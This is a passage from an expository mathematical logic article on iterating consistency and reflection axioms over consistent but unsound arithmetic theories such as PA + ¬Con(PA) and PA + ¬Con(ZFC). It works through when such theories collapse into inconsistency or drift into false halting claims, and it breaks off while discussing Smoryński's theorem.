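# Adding Reflection Principles to a Consistent but Unsound Theory

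## What it means for a theory to endorse itself

In mathematical logic, a reflection principle for a theory is a statement, or a family of statements, that whatever the theory proves is true. The weakest one in common use is the statement that the theory proves no contradiction. A logician who accepts a theory can add such a principle as a new axiom to get a stronger theory, then repeat the process. Alan Turing studied sequences of such theories in 1939, and Solomon Feferman took this work much further in 1962. The usual starting point is a theory that proves only true statements, such as ordinary arithmetic.

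A reasoner can take the same step with a theory that is consistent but proves some false statements. The new axiom then endorses a theory that contains errors. Whether this does harm, and how soon anyone would notice, depends on the kind of error and the kind of axiom.

### Arithmetic and three grades of reliability

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, both precise enough for a machine to check whether a given string of symbols is a proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern successor, addition and multiplication, and they include induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula can express, so it has infinitely many, but a machine can recognise them (Stanford Encyclopedia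 of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). T is the base theory, the one the reasoner starts from. It contains all of PA, perhaps with further axioms, and a program can recognise T's axioms. "True" always means true of the ordinary natural numbers, whatever T proves about them.

Logicians rank arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers, the phrases "there is a number" and "for every number". For a computer program p, "p halts" means "there is a number k such that p has halted after k steps", with no limit on k. This is a Σ1 sentence, which is true exactly when some number passes a mechanical check. Its negation, "p never halts", is a Π1 sentence, which is true exactly when every number passes such a check. "p halts on every input" means "for every input there is a number of steps after which p has halted", which is Π2, and its negation, "there is an input on which p runs for ever",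 is Σ2. In general, a Σn sentence opens with "there is" and has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, while a Πn sentence has n blocks but opens with "for every". Negation turns one kind into the other. The Σ0 sentences, also called Π0, have only bounded quantifiers, as in "p has halted after k steps for some k below a thousand", so a finite calculation settles them. Under the definition in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2023), every Σn or Πn sentence also counts as both Σn+1 and Πn+1.

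T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. T is Σn-sound if every Σn sentence it proves is true. Σ1-soundness means that whenever T proves that a program halts, the program does halt. A sound theory is Σn-sound for every n. A Σn-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false Σn sentence "0 = 1". But a theory can be consistent without being Σ1-sound, and Σn-sound for some n without being sound.

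### Where a consistent theory can go wrong

Consistency limits which false sentences a theory containing PA can prove. Suppose, for example, that p halts after 5,312 steps. A finite calculation traces the run of p, and PA proves the outcome of every such calculation, so PA proves "p has halted after 5,312 steps". It follows by pure logic that there is a number k such that p has halted after k steps. PA therefore proves "p halts", and so does every theory that contains PA. These theories prove every other true Σ1 sentence in the same way. Logicians call this property Σ1-completeness, and Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, proves it for a theory far weaker than PA that has no induction axioms.

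Suppose a Π1 sentence is false, such as "p never halts" when p does halt. The sentence then has a counterexample, here the halting of p, and T proves that the counterexample exists because T is Σ1-complete. If T also proved "p never halts", T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves no false Π1 sentence. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. If any consistent extension of PA proves it, then it is true, whatever the theory's other axioms are.

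The protection works in only one direction. T may prove "p halts" when p actually runs forever, and no calculation can refute this, since each one shows only that p has not halted yet. T then proves that p halts at some step, but also proves, for each particular number k, that p has not halted after k steps. A theory is called ω-inconsistent when it proves that some number has a property while refuting the property for each of 0, 1, 2, and so on. Such a theory can still be consistent, because a formal proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the refutations, though a person who could survey all the numbers at once would treat the result as a contradiction. Non-standard models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, give another way to see how this is possible. They are structures in which all the axioms hold but which contain extra elements beyond every ordinary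 number, and the supposed halting time of p is one of these extra elements.

A similar asymmetry holds at every level. Suppose T is Σn-sound and proves a Πn+1 sentence, "for every x, σ(x)", where σ(x) is Σn. Then T proves σ(0), σ(1), σ(2) and so on. These are all Σn sentences, so they are all true, and therefore the general statement is true. Σn-soundness thus implies Πn+1-soundness. It follows that if T has any false theorems, the lowest of them in the hierarchy is an existence claim, and any false universal theorems are at higher levels.

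A third way to describe the same grade of reliability is n-consistency. T is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. If T proves a false Σn sentence, then T is inconsistent with the negation of that sentence, which is a true Πn sentence. Conversely, if T is inconsistent with some true Πn sentence π, then T proves not-π, which is a false Σn sentence. So n-consistency, Σn-soundness and Πn+1-soundness are equivalent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, state this equivalence and add that a fragment of arithmetic much weaker than PA proves it. A reasoner working inside T can therefore use the three descriptions interchangeably.

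### What T cannot prove about itself

Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers. A machine can check whether a number x codes a T-proof of the sentence coded by y. "T proves φ" can therefore be expressed as an arithmetical sentence, Prov(φ), which is Σ1 because it amounts to the existence of a number that codes a T-proof of φ. The consistency statement Con(T) is the negation of Prov(0 = 1), so it is the Π1 sentence that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1.

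Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). The formalised version is that T itself proves the sentence "if Con(T), then T does not prove Con(T)".

The proof rests on three facts about Prov.

1. If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ). This is Σ1-completeness again, since Prov(φ) is then a true Σ1 sentence.
2. T proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the step from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ.
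3. T proves "if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ))", which is the first fact with its proof carried out inside T.

Gödel constructed a sentence G which T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". Suppose T proved G. By the first fact, T would prove Prov(G), and by the equivalence it would also prove the negation of Prov(G), so T would be inconsistent. The second and third facts allow us to repeat this argument within T, so T proves "if Con(T), then T does not prove G". By the equivalence, T then proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G and would therefore be inconsistent.

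T does not prove Con(T) exactly when T remains consistent with the negation of Con(T) added as an axiom. Gödel's theorem therefore also gives a way to construct consistent theories with false axioms. The simplest example is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

How Con(T) describes provability matters. Smith considers an alternative in which a proof is "consistency-minded" if no proof with a smaller number ends in the negation of its conclusion. When T is consistent, all its proofs are consistency-minded, so the new notion gives the same theorems. But a weak theory of arithmetic proves, for any T, even an inconsistent one, that no two consistency-minded proofs contradict each other. The result therefore carries no information about T, and an agent that adopted it as evidence of its own consistency would gain nothing. Useful endorsement requires the ordinary notion of proof and a straightforward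 description of the axioms, which must be updated as axioms are added.

Löb's theorem extends the barrier from consistency to reflection axioms in general, which have the form "if T proves φ, then φ". If T proves such an axiom, then T already proves φ. T therefore proves reflection axioms only for its own theorems, and an agent that wants the rest must add them as new axioms.

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives a short argument that a single reflection axiom is enough to make a theory inconsistent. Suppose T proves the reflection axiom "if Prov(G), then G". By the construction of G, T also proves "if Prov(G), then not-G". T therefore proves not-Prov(G), which is equivalent to G. Since T proves G, it also proves Prov(G), which contradicts not-Prov(G).

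### Five kinds of endorsement

An agent that extends T from outside has several statements to choose from.

| Endorsement | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Con(T) | T proves no contradiction | one Π1 sentence |
| n-consistency, nCon(T) | every Σn sentence that T proves is true | one Πn+1 sentence |
| Local reflection, Rfn(T) | if T proves φ, then φ | one axiom for each sentence φ |
| Uniform reflection, RFN(T) | for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x) | one axiom for each formula φ(x) |
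| Global reflection | everything T proves is true | one sentence, using a truth predicate |

Con(T) is the lowest case, 0Con(T). It says only that T proves no contradiction, but it is equivalent to the claim that every Π1 theorem of T is true, so *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) treats Con(PA) as a minimal soundness principle for PA. The proof is the counterexample argument above, carried out inside arithmetic. If a Π1 theorem of T were false, T would prove a counterexample to it and so be inconsistent. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) records a version of the equivalence for a base theory far weaker than PA. The result is slightly disappointing because Con(T) covers exactly the class of sentences for which a consistent theory cannot have false theorems anyway. It leaves out the Σ1 sentences, where false theorems first become possible, and to endorse T on those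 the agent needs 1Con(T) or more.

Local reflection is already much stronger than Con(T), even though it looks like a platitude. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2015) identifies its weakest instance: when φ is 0 = 1, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is just Con(T). So adding local reflection to a consistent theory always yields something new. Now let φ be the negation of Con(T). If T proved φ, then φ would be true by reflection, contradicting Con(T). Hence T does not prove the negation of Con(T), so T plus Con(T) is consistent. By repeating this argument, the agent can derive as many successive consistency statements as it likes after adding local reflection only once.

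Local reflection lets an agent trust T about φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each by a separate axiom, but a proof can use only finitely many of these. Uniform reflection covers every x with one axiom. RFN(T) amounts to all the statements nCon(T) taken together. A 1968 theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, which Cordón–Franco and colleagues cite, shows the difference in strength. Primitive recursive arithmetic is a weak theory with induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Adding uniform reflection for it gives exactly PA, which has the full induction scheme. To see why, suppose 0 has some property φ, and the successor of any number with φ has φ too. For each particular k, the weak theory proves that φ(k) follows from these two assumptions, by applying the second one k times. It also proves that such a proof exists for every k. Uniform reflection then lets us infer that φ(k) follows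 from the assumptions for every k, which is induction for φ.

People who call a theory sound usually mean global reflection, which is the one endorsement that the language of arithmetic cannot express. For each fixed n, some formula defines truth for Σn sentences, so one sentence can express nCon(T). Alfred Tarski proved that no formula defines truth for all sentences at once, so the agent must add a new predicate, "is true", and axioms for it. Halbach explains that the strength of global reflection then depends heavily on those axioms. Axioms that only allow inferences between "'φ' is true" and φ typically add no more than local or uniform reflection would. Compositional axioms (a conjunction is true when both parts are true, a negation when the negated sentence is not, and so on), with induction extended to the new predicate, prove global reflection for PA.

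### The loop

The self-extending agent picks one kind of endorsement and applies it repeatedly. It starts with S0 = T and forms each S(j+1) by adding to S(j) the chosen soundness statement about S(j). Each such step is an endorsement round. The new axiom is about S(j), so Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. But the theorem also applies to S(j+1), which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so there is always another round to take. Turing continued past the finite rounds by combining the theorems of all of them into one theory and extending that theory in turn. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting T commits a person to even the first step (the claim that it does is the implicit commitment thesis), but the mathematics that follows is the same either way.

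When T is sound, the loop introduces no errors. Everything S0 proves is true, so a statement that S0 is consistent or sound is also true. S1 therefore has only true axioms, and because logical inference preserves truth, it has only true theorems. The same reasoning applies to each step from S(j) to S(j+1). The agent also learns a new truth in every round, because S(j+1) proves Con(S(j)), which S(j) does not prove.

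Without soundness, this argument fails at its first step. The loop will not repair T, because each round adds axioms and removes none, so every false theorem of T remains a theorem of every later theory. The consistency of T guarantees that Con(T) is true, but adding a true axiom to a theory with false ones can still do damage.

The damage can take two forms. In a collapse, the extended theory becomes inconsistent and proves every sentence. This happens in the first round if T proves the false sentence "T is inconsistent" and the agent adds Con(T). In a drift, the extended theory stays consistent but proves false Σ1 sentences that it did not prove before. For example, suppose T proves "either T is inconsistent or p halts" without proving either half, and p runs forever. Adding Con(T), which is true, rules out the first half, so S1 proves the false sentence "p halts".

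Endorsing an unsound theory can mean adding a false axiom. If T proves that p halts but p does not halt, then 1Con(T) is false. Uniform and global reflection carry the same risk. By contrast, every axiom that the first round of local reflection adds beyond what T already proves is true. If T proves φ, then T already proves "if T proves φ, then φ", so that axiom adds nothing, even when φ is false. If T does not prove φ, the axiom is true because its first half is false. Yet local reflection contains Con(T), so adding it makes T inconsistent whenever adding Con(T) does.

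A flawed theory can also go through a round of endorsement with no visible change in its errors. An extension is conservative for a class of sentences if it proves no new sentence of that class. If T is consistent and the endorsement is conservative over T for Σ1 sentences, it can cause neither collapse nor drift. The extended theory still proves the old false theorems, and now it also endorses them.

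So if T is merely consistent, the agent may reach a contradiction in the first round of the loop or the hundredth, or it may keep adding false claims about halting programs without ever reaching a contradiction. The outcome depends on which falsehoods T proves. The definitions don't specify these, so we have to examine particular theories to find out which outcome occurs.

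## A theory that says arithmetic is inconsistent

The first theory we examine comes from Gödel's second theorem. It is U0 = PA + ¬Con(PA), where ¬ means "not", so it adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Logicians cite it when asked how a consistent theory could prove anything false. Raatikainen (2006) gave this answer in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, and Halbach uses the theory as a deliberately "silly example" of one that contradicts its own consistency statement. The theory is simple enough that we can work out in full how endorsement affects it. A small change to its axiom then gives theories that fail only after as many rounds of endorsement as we like.

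### What U0 gets right and wrong

PA is sound and therefore consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it does not prove Con(PA). It follows that U0 is consistent too. U0's extra axiom is the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1", which is false because PA is consistent.

Raatikainen started from the premise that PA proves neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA). Koskensilta (2006), replying under the same title, pointed out that for consistent theories in general, Gödel's theorem shows only that they don't prove their own consistency. A theory that is not Σ1-sound may wrongly prove its own inconsistency. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, make the same distinction in computer-checked proofs. They show that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic never proves its own consistency, but they assume Σ1-soundness to show that it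 never proves its own inconsistency. They also verify that PA is Σ1-sound. Raatikainen's premise therefore holds, but the corresponding claim about U0 is false.

U0 contains PA, so it proves every theorem of PA and the correct result of every finite calculation. For any particular number, such as 17 or ten to the power of a thousand, a mechanical check shows that the number does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1, and U0 proves this. U0 also proves that no number below a trillion codes such a proof, and likewise for any other specific bound.

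U0 proves no false Π1 sentences, because no consistent theory containing PA does. It proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as PA, which means the false axiom is conservative over PA for that class. For example, an agent working in U0 could prove Goldbach's conjecture only if PA already proves it. Suppose U0 proves a Π1 sentence π. Then PA proves "if ¬π, then Con(PA)", so PA + ¬π proves Con(PA). Because ¬π is a Σ1 sentence, PA + ¬π also proves that PA proves ¬π, by Σ1-completeness carried out inside the theory. Adding a theorem of PA to PA as an axiom cannot make it inconsistent, and PA + ¬π proves this too, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬π is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves π.

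The simplest false theorems of U0 are existence claims, and there are many of them. U0 proves that PA is inconsistent, and PA proves that everything follows from a contradiction, so U0 proves "PA proves φ" for every sentence φ. If a program searches through all PA-proofs for a proof of φ and halts when it finds one, then U0 proves that the program halts, whatever φ is. This is false whenever PA does not prove φ.

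### The proof that no number codes

For each number n, U0 proves that n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1. U0 also proves that some number does code such a proof, so it is ω-inconsistent. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) notes that no sound theory is ω-inconsistent.

U0 still contains no contradiction. Yan Sheng explains on a mathematics blog that "U0 refutes every candidate" is a statement we make about U0 from outside, and that no single proof in U0 can use all of those refutations.

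Since U0 is consistent but false of the ordinary numbers, it has models, and all of them are non-standard. In each model, some element e beyond the ordinary numbers satisfies the formula "x codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". If we decoded e with the model's own arithmetic, we would find a first line, a second line and so on, each of which passes the formal test for being an axiom or following from earlier lines. But the number of lines, or the number of symbols in some line, would be larger than every ordinary number.

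For each ordinary number n, PA proves that its fragment with induction only for Σn formulas is consistent. Those consistency statements hold in the structure, so the supposed proof coded by e cannot stay within any such fragment. It must use induction for a "formula" with more quantifier alternations than any ordinary number. No such formula exists outside the structure, so e does not code anything a person could write down, even in principle.

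### A true axiom that destroys the theory

U0 proves its own inconsistency, in three steps.

1. Every PA-proof is also a U0-proof, because U0 contains the axioms of PA, and PA proves this fact.
2. PA therefore proves "if PA is inconsistent, then U0 is inconsistent".
3. U0 has "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, so U0 proves ¬Con(U0).

Suppose an agent starts the loop at S0 = U0 and adds the consistency statement Con(U0). The resulting theory S1 contains Con(U0) as an axiom and also proves ¬Con(U0), so the loop produces an inconsistent theory in its first round.

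Con(U0) is true, and the agent had good reason to want it, but adding it to the consistent theory U0 produces an inconsistent one. The converse of the implication in step 2 also holds. If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA), so PA remains consistent when we add ¬Con(PA). PA proves this conditional because it proves the formalised version of Gödel's theorem. Hence PA proves that Con(U0) and Con(PA) are equivalent, so an agent that adds Con(U0) to U0 is adding a sentence equivalent to the negation of U0's extra axiom. Adding Con(U0) to PA alone gives PA + Con(PA), which is sound, but adding it to U0 gives a theory that proves 0 = 1 and every false Π1 sentence, none of which U0 proved.

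Local reflection contains Con(U0), so it causes the same collapse, but even a single reflection axiom can cause drift. U0 proves that U0 is inconsistent, so it proves "U0 proves φ" for every φ. Inside U0, the axiom "if U0 proves φ, then φ" is therefore equivalent to φ. Suppose φ is "p halts", for a program p that U0 proves neither to halt nor to run for ever. Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem supplies such a program. Arnon (2013), in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, quotes Richard Heck's remark that this version applies to U0 because it assumes only consistency. The program p must run for ever, because U0 proves every true halting statement. The reflection axiom for "p halts" is true, since U0 does not prove that p halts, and it appears to add nothing. But when the agent adds it, the new theory proves the false statement that p halts.

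If a Σ1-sound theory T proves "T proves φ", then T does prove φ. Saitou and Noguchi call this property Kreisel's condition and use it in place of Σ1-soundness. U0 violates the condition for every sentence that U0 does not prove.

### Postponing the collapse

A different choice of false axiom delays the contradiction. Let PA(0) be PA, and let PA(k+1) be PA(k) + Con(PA(k)). An agent reaches these theories by starting from PA and adding consistency statements, and all of them are sound. Let Uk be PA + ¬Con(PA(k)). For k = 0 this is U0 again.

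Every Uk is consistent. Otherwise PA would prove Con(PA(k)), and so would PA(k), which contains PA. This is impossible by Gödel's theorem, because PA(k) is consistent. Every Uk also has a false axiom, because PA(k) is consistent, but this axiom gets weaker as k grows. A contradiction in PA(k) is also a contradiction in PA(k+1), so U0 proves the false axiom of U1, U1 proves that of U2, and so on.

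When k = 1, the axiom of U1 states that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, or equivalently, that PA proves its own inconsistency. U1 is weaker than U0 because it leaves open whether PA is inconsistent.

In the first round the agent adds Con(U1). PA proves that this is equivalent to Con(PA). If U1 is consistent, so is PA, which is part of it. Conversely, suppose U1 is inconsistent. Then PA proves Con(PA(1)), and since PA is part of PA(1), PA also proves Con(PA). By Gödel's theorem PA is inconsistent. So after one round the agent has

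S1 = PA + Con(PA) + ¬Con(PA(1)) = PA(1) + ¬Con(PA(1)).

This theory is consistent, because PA(1) is consistent and does not prove Con(PA(1)). But it is built from PA(1) in the same way that U0 is built from PA. It contains PA(1) and proves that PA(1) is inconsistent, so it proves its own inconsistency. Adding Con(S1) in the second round therefore makes the theory inconsistent, so U1 stays consistent for exactly one round.

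The same argument works for every k. The claim is that for each j from 0 to k, the theory after j rounds is

S(j) = PA(j) + ¬Con(PA(k)).

For j = 0 this is the definition of Uk. Suppose it holds for some j no greater than k. If S(j) is inconsistent, then PA(j) proves Con(PA(k)). PA(j) is part of PA(k), so PA(j) also proves Con(PA(j)), and by Gödel's theorem PA(j) is inconsistent. In the other direction, if PA(j) is inconsistent, so is S(j), which contains it. PA can carry out both halves of this argument, and so it proves that Con(S(j)) and Con(PA(j)) are equivalent. Adding the new axiom therefore turns PA(j) into PA(j+1) and leaves the false axiom in place:

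S(j+1) = PA(j+1) + ¬Con(PA(k)).

This theory is consistent as long as j + 1 is at most k, because PA(j+1) is part of PA(k) and PA(k) does not prove Con(PA(k)). When j reaches k, the agent adds Con(PA(k)) to a theory that contains ¬Con(PA(k)), so Uk stays consistent for exactly k rounds and becomes inconsistent in round k + 1.

The proof also shows that an agent starting from Uk adds the same axioms, up to equivalence in PA, as an agent starting from PA, and that all of these axioms are true. The agents differ only in the false sentence that the first one started with, and no contradiction follows from that sentence for k rounds.

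*Some observations on the FGH theorem* (Kurahashi 2021) defines the height of a consistent theory T extending PA, which measures this delay. Let Con¹(T) be equivalent to Con(T), and let Conⁿ⁺¹(T) be the statement that T does not refute Conⁿ(T). The height of T is the least n ≥ 1 for which T proves ¬Conⁿ(T), or infinity if there is no such n. After n rounds the agent's theory is equivalent to T + Conⁿ(T), so if T has finite height n, the agent's theory becomes inconsistent in round n. Uk has height k + 1, and every Σ1-sound theory has infinite height.

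### The rounds before the contradiction

Adding reflection to Uk does harm even in the k rounds through which the theory stays consistent. Suppose that T is consistent and proves "p halts", although p runs forever. The usual method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence ρ that PA proves equivalent to "p halts at some step x, and no number up to x codes a T-proof of ρ". This is a Σ1 sentence, and it is false because p never halts.

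T does not prove ρ. If it did, some number m would code the proof. A finite calculation would confirm that p has not halted before step m and that m codes a T-proof of ρ. Together these facts imply that ρ is false, so T would both prove and refute ρ.

However, T + Con(T) does prove ρ. T already proves that p halts at some step x. If ρ is false, then some number up to x codes a T-proof of ρ, and T can prove by a finite calculation that this number turned up before p halted. T would then both prove and refute ρ, which Con(T) rules out, so ρ holds.

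Kurahashi's paper uses witness comparison throughout, the method of asking which of two events has the smaller witness. Witness comparison implies that whenever the loop adds Con(T) to a theory T that is consistent but not Σ1-sound, the extended theory proves a false Σ1 sentence that T did not prove. If the extended theory is consistent, the round is a case of drift. The agent that starts from Uk therefore drifts in each of the first k rounds and then collapses.

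### Worlds and ranks

Provability logic lets us read off the collapse count directly. It treats "PA proves" as an operator, written □, and uses ⊥ for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivial truth, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. The dual operator is ◇, where ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A and means that PA does not refute A, or equivalently that PA + A is consistent. Con(PA) is ◇⊤, and Con(PA(1)) is ◇◇⊤. In general, Con(PA(k)) is ⊤ preceded by k + 1 diamonds, and the axiom of Uk is ⊥ preceded by k + 1 boxes.

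The standard provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives two axiom schemes in addition to those of propositional logic. The first, □(A → B) → (□A → □B), means that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. The second, □(□A → A) → □A, formalizes Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved that GL's theorems are exactly the provability principles that PA proves for all sentences.

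GL has models made of finitely many worlds joined by arrows. No arrow leads from a world to itself, and if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, then one leads from u to w. □A is true at a world when A is true at every world its arrows reach. A dead end is a world with no outgoing arrows, so □A is true there for every A, including ⊥. The rank of a world is the length of the longest path from it to a dead end.

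A world can be thought of as a way things might be that PA does not rule out. In a world of rank 0, PA is inconsistent. At rank 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. At rank 2, the same is true of PA(1), and so on. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (Icard and Joosten, 2020) uses the fact that a world's rank alone determines the truth of any formula without propositional letters, that is, any formula built only from ⊥, □ and the logical connectives. It defines rank n by the formula ◇ⁿ⊤ ∧ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. In arithmetic, for n ≥ 1, this formula means that PA(n−1) is consistent and PA(n) is not. The ordinary natural numbers have no finite rank, since every PA(n) is consistent.

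The axiom of Uk is true at ranks 0 to k and false above them. If a theory allows the ranks from m to k, its consistency statement is true at exactly the worlds from which an arrow reaches an allowed rank, which are the worlds of rank m + 1 or more. Each endorsement round adds the consistency statement and so removes the lowest allowed rank, while the false axiom continues to exclude every rank above k. For k = 3 the rounds are as follows, with each new axiom in its simplest equivalent form.

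| Stage | Axiom added | Resulting theory | Ranks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | PA + ¬Con(PA(3)) | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Round 1 | Con(PA) | PA(1) + ¬Con(PA(3)) | 1, 2, 3 |
| Round 2 | Con(PA(1)) | PA(2) + ¬Con(PA(3)) | 2, 3 |
| Round 3 | Con(PA(2)) | PA(3) + ¬Con(PA(3)) | 3 |
| Round 4 | Con(PA(3)) | inconsistent | none |

U3 proves at the start that the theory after round 3 will be inconsistent, because that theory contains PA(3). In fact, the theory after round 3 is consistent, and the contradiction appears one round later, when the agent adds that theory's consistency statement. An agent that starts from PA can keep adding consistency statements forever without reaching a contradiction.

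The picture also applies to theories outside the family Uk. *On GL* (Boolos 2010) treats the normal form theorem for letterless formulas: each is equivalent to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on under "and", "or" and "not". A letterless formula therefore holds either at finitely many ranks or at all but finitely many, and the true ones hold at all but finitely many. If the agent adds a false one to PA and the resulting theory is consistent, that theory allows a finite number m of ranks. Each round removes the lowest remaining rank, so the theory collapses in round m, regardless of how high the ranks are. For example, PA(100) + ¬Con(PA(100)) allows only rank 100 and collapses in the first round, while U100 allows 101 ranks and survives a hundred rounds.

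### How much survival shows

If a theory survives N rounds of consistency endorsement, its height is greater than N, but it may still be unsound, or even Σ1-unsound. UN, for example, survives N rounds and has a false Σ1 axiom. This holds for every N, so no number of rounds would let the agent conclude that its starting theory was free of error. Extending the run past all the finite rounds would not establish Σ1-soundness either. *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017) shows that, over a weak theory of arithmetic, the 1-consistency statement is stronger than every iterate of the ordinary consistency statement, including the transfinite ones.

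Local reflection, a stronger endorsement, makes every Uk inconsistent in the first round, however large k is. Uk proves ¬Con(PA(k)), and one round of local reflection on Uk yields any number of successive consistency statements, including the one that contradicts ¬Con(PA(k)). The family therefore doesn't answer a question that Halbach leaves open. He is looking for natural theories that become inconsistent only after a good number of rounds of local or uniform reflection, and remarks that less natural ones are easy to find.

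The delay in Uk is always finite because its false axiom concerns the consistency of theories that the loop reaches. After enough rounds, the agent arrives at PA(k) and adds the negation of its own axiom. The loop may never add the negation of a false axiom about a theory far beyond its reach, such as the axiom in PA + ¬Con(ZFC) that standard set theory is inconsistent.

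## A theory that says set theory is inconsistent

ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the standard axiomatic theory of sets, and nearly all of mathematics can be formalized in it. Let W be PA + ¬Con(ZFC). Its extra axiom is the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1". If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, this axiom is false, so W, like U0, is not Σ1-sound. W proves the same Π1 sentences as PA, by the argument used for U0 with ZFC in place of PA. If ZFC were inconsistent, the axiom would be true, W would be sound, and endorsing W would do no harm.

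One round of local reflection makes every Uk inconsistent. W stays consistent under the stronger principle of uniform reflection, through all the finite rounds and far beyond them. It also drifts in each of those rounds.

### Why no contradiction appears

In ZFC we can define the set of natural numbers and what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of that set. (Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition only in the language of arithmetic itself.) ZFC proves that all the axioms of PA are true in this sense.

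Let Z be ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), so Z is consistent. Z proves that every axiom of W is true of the natural numbers, because ZFC already proves this for the axioms of PA, and ¬Con(ZFC) is an axiom of Z. So Z proves that W is sound. W is not sound, but the argument needs only the consistency of Z.

We can now repeat inside Z the proof that the loop keeps a sound theory sound. If everything W proves is true, then every axiom of RFN(W) is true, so S1 = W + RFN(W) has only true theorems. The same holds for S2, S3 and so on.

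The agent can also continue past the finite rounds by numbering its rounds with positions in a computable ordering of the natural numbers. Its theory at each position consists of W and the uniform reflection axioms about its theories at all earlier positions. An ordering is well-founded if it contains no infinite descending sequence. In a well-founded ordering, if a property holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier positions, then it holds at every position. So if ZFC proves that an ordering is well-founded, Z proves that the agent's theory at every position has only true axioms.

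Suppose the theory at some position were inconsistent. Some particular number would then code a proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms, and Z would prove that it does, because a finite calculation can check this. Since Z also proves that all theorems of this theory are true, Z would prove 0 = 1. But Z is consistent, so the agent never reaches a contradiction along such an ordering.

ZFC proves that orderings much longer than the sequence of finite rounds are well-founded. One is the ordering of length ε₀, which Gerhard Gentzen used in 1936 to prove PA consistent. PA cannot prove that this ordering is well-founded.

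Łełyk and Walsh use the same device, which they credit to Albert Visser. Working in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), they assume that ZF is inconsistent and derive the consistency of certain arithmetical theories. Gödel's second theorem then shows that those theories really are consistent. The theories in Visser's construction are not Σ1-sound either.

### When a contradiction would appear

The agent that starts from W can also prove that an agent starting from PA would begin with exactly the same theorems. By formalised Σ1-completeness, PA proves "if φ, then PA proves φ" for every Σ1 sentence φ. W has the Σ1 sentence ¬Con(ZFC) as an axiom, so W proves that PA proves ¬Con(ZFC), and therefore that the extra axiom is redundant. In fact PA does not prove ¬Con(ZFC), because PA is sound.

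Over W, therefore, uniform reflection for W is equivalent to uniform reflection for PA. After one round the agent has

S1 = PA + RFN(PA) + ¬Con(ZFC).

The same reasoning applies in the next round, with PA + RFN(PA) in place of PA, and an argument using Löb's theorem extends it past the finite rounds. At every stage, the agent that started from W has the same theory as the agent that started from PA, plus the original false axiom. The first agent therefore reaches a contradiction exactly when the second proves Con(ZFC). Neither happens along an ordering that ZFC proves to be well-founded.

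Adding consistency statements along some other orderings does make W inconsistent. Turing showed in 1939 how to build any true Π1 sentence into the description of an ordering, so that repeated consistency statements along the ordering prove the sentence soon after the finite rounds. Applying his method to Con(ZFC) gives a description that makes W inconsistent. The ordering is well-founded, but ZFC cannot prove this. An agent would need to know that ZFC is consistent before it had good reason to follow that ordering.

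### New falsehoods that do not count

S1 proves some false sentences that W does not, but for an uninteresting reason. Both theories prove ¬Con(ZFC), and S1 also proves Con(W), which W does not. So S1 proves "ZFC is inconsistent and W is consistent". This is false because its first half is false, and W does not prove it because W does not prove the second half. We can conjoin any false theorem of any theory with any new theorem, even a true and useful one, so such a conjunction shows only that the original theory already proved something false.

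The conjunction is not a Σ1 sentence, since Con(W) is Π1, and this trick is not available for Σ1 sentences. Every theory containing PA already proves all the true Σ1 sentences, so any new one that an extension proves must itself be false. It is a wrong claim that some search succeeds or some program halts. This is why drift concerns Σ1 sentences, and we need to know whether adding Con(W) to W produces any new Σ1 theorems.

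### Smoryński's theorem

Craig Smoryński answered this question for all consistent base theories by proving that Con(T) is Σ1-conservative over T if and only if T is Σ1-sound. Kogure and Kurahashi trace the theorem to his *Calculating self-referential statements* (1980). In *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (1981), Smoryński called the theorem his favourite application of the self-referential sentence used in its proof.

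If T is Σ1-sound, then so is T + Con(T). Every Σ1 theorem of T + Con(T) is then true, so T already proves it. The other direction is the one that matters for W, and it generalises the argument for drift in Uk.

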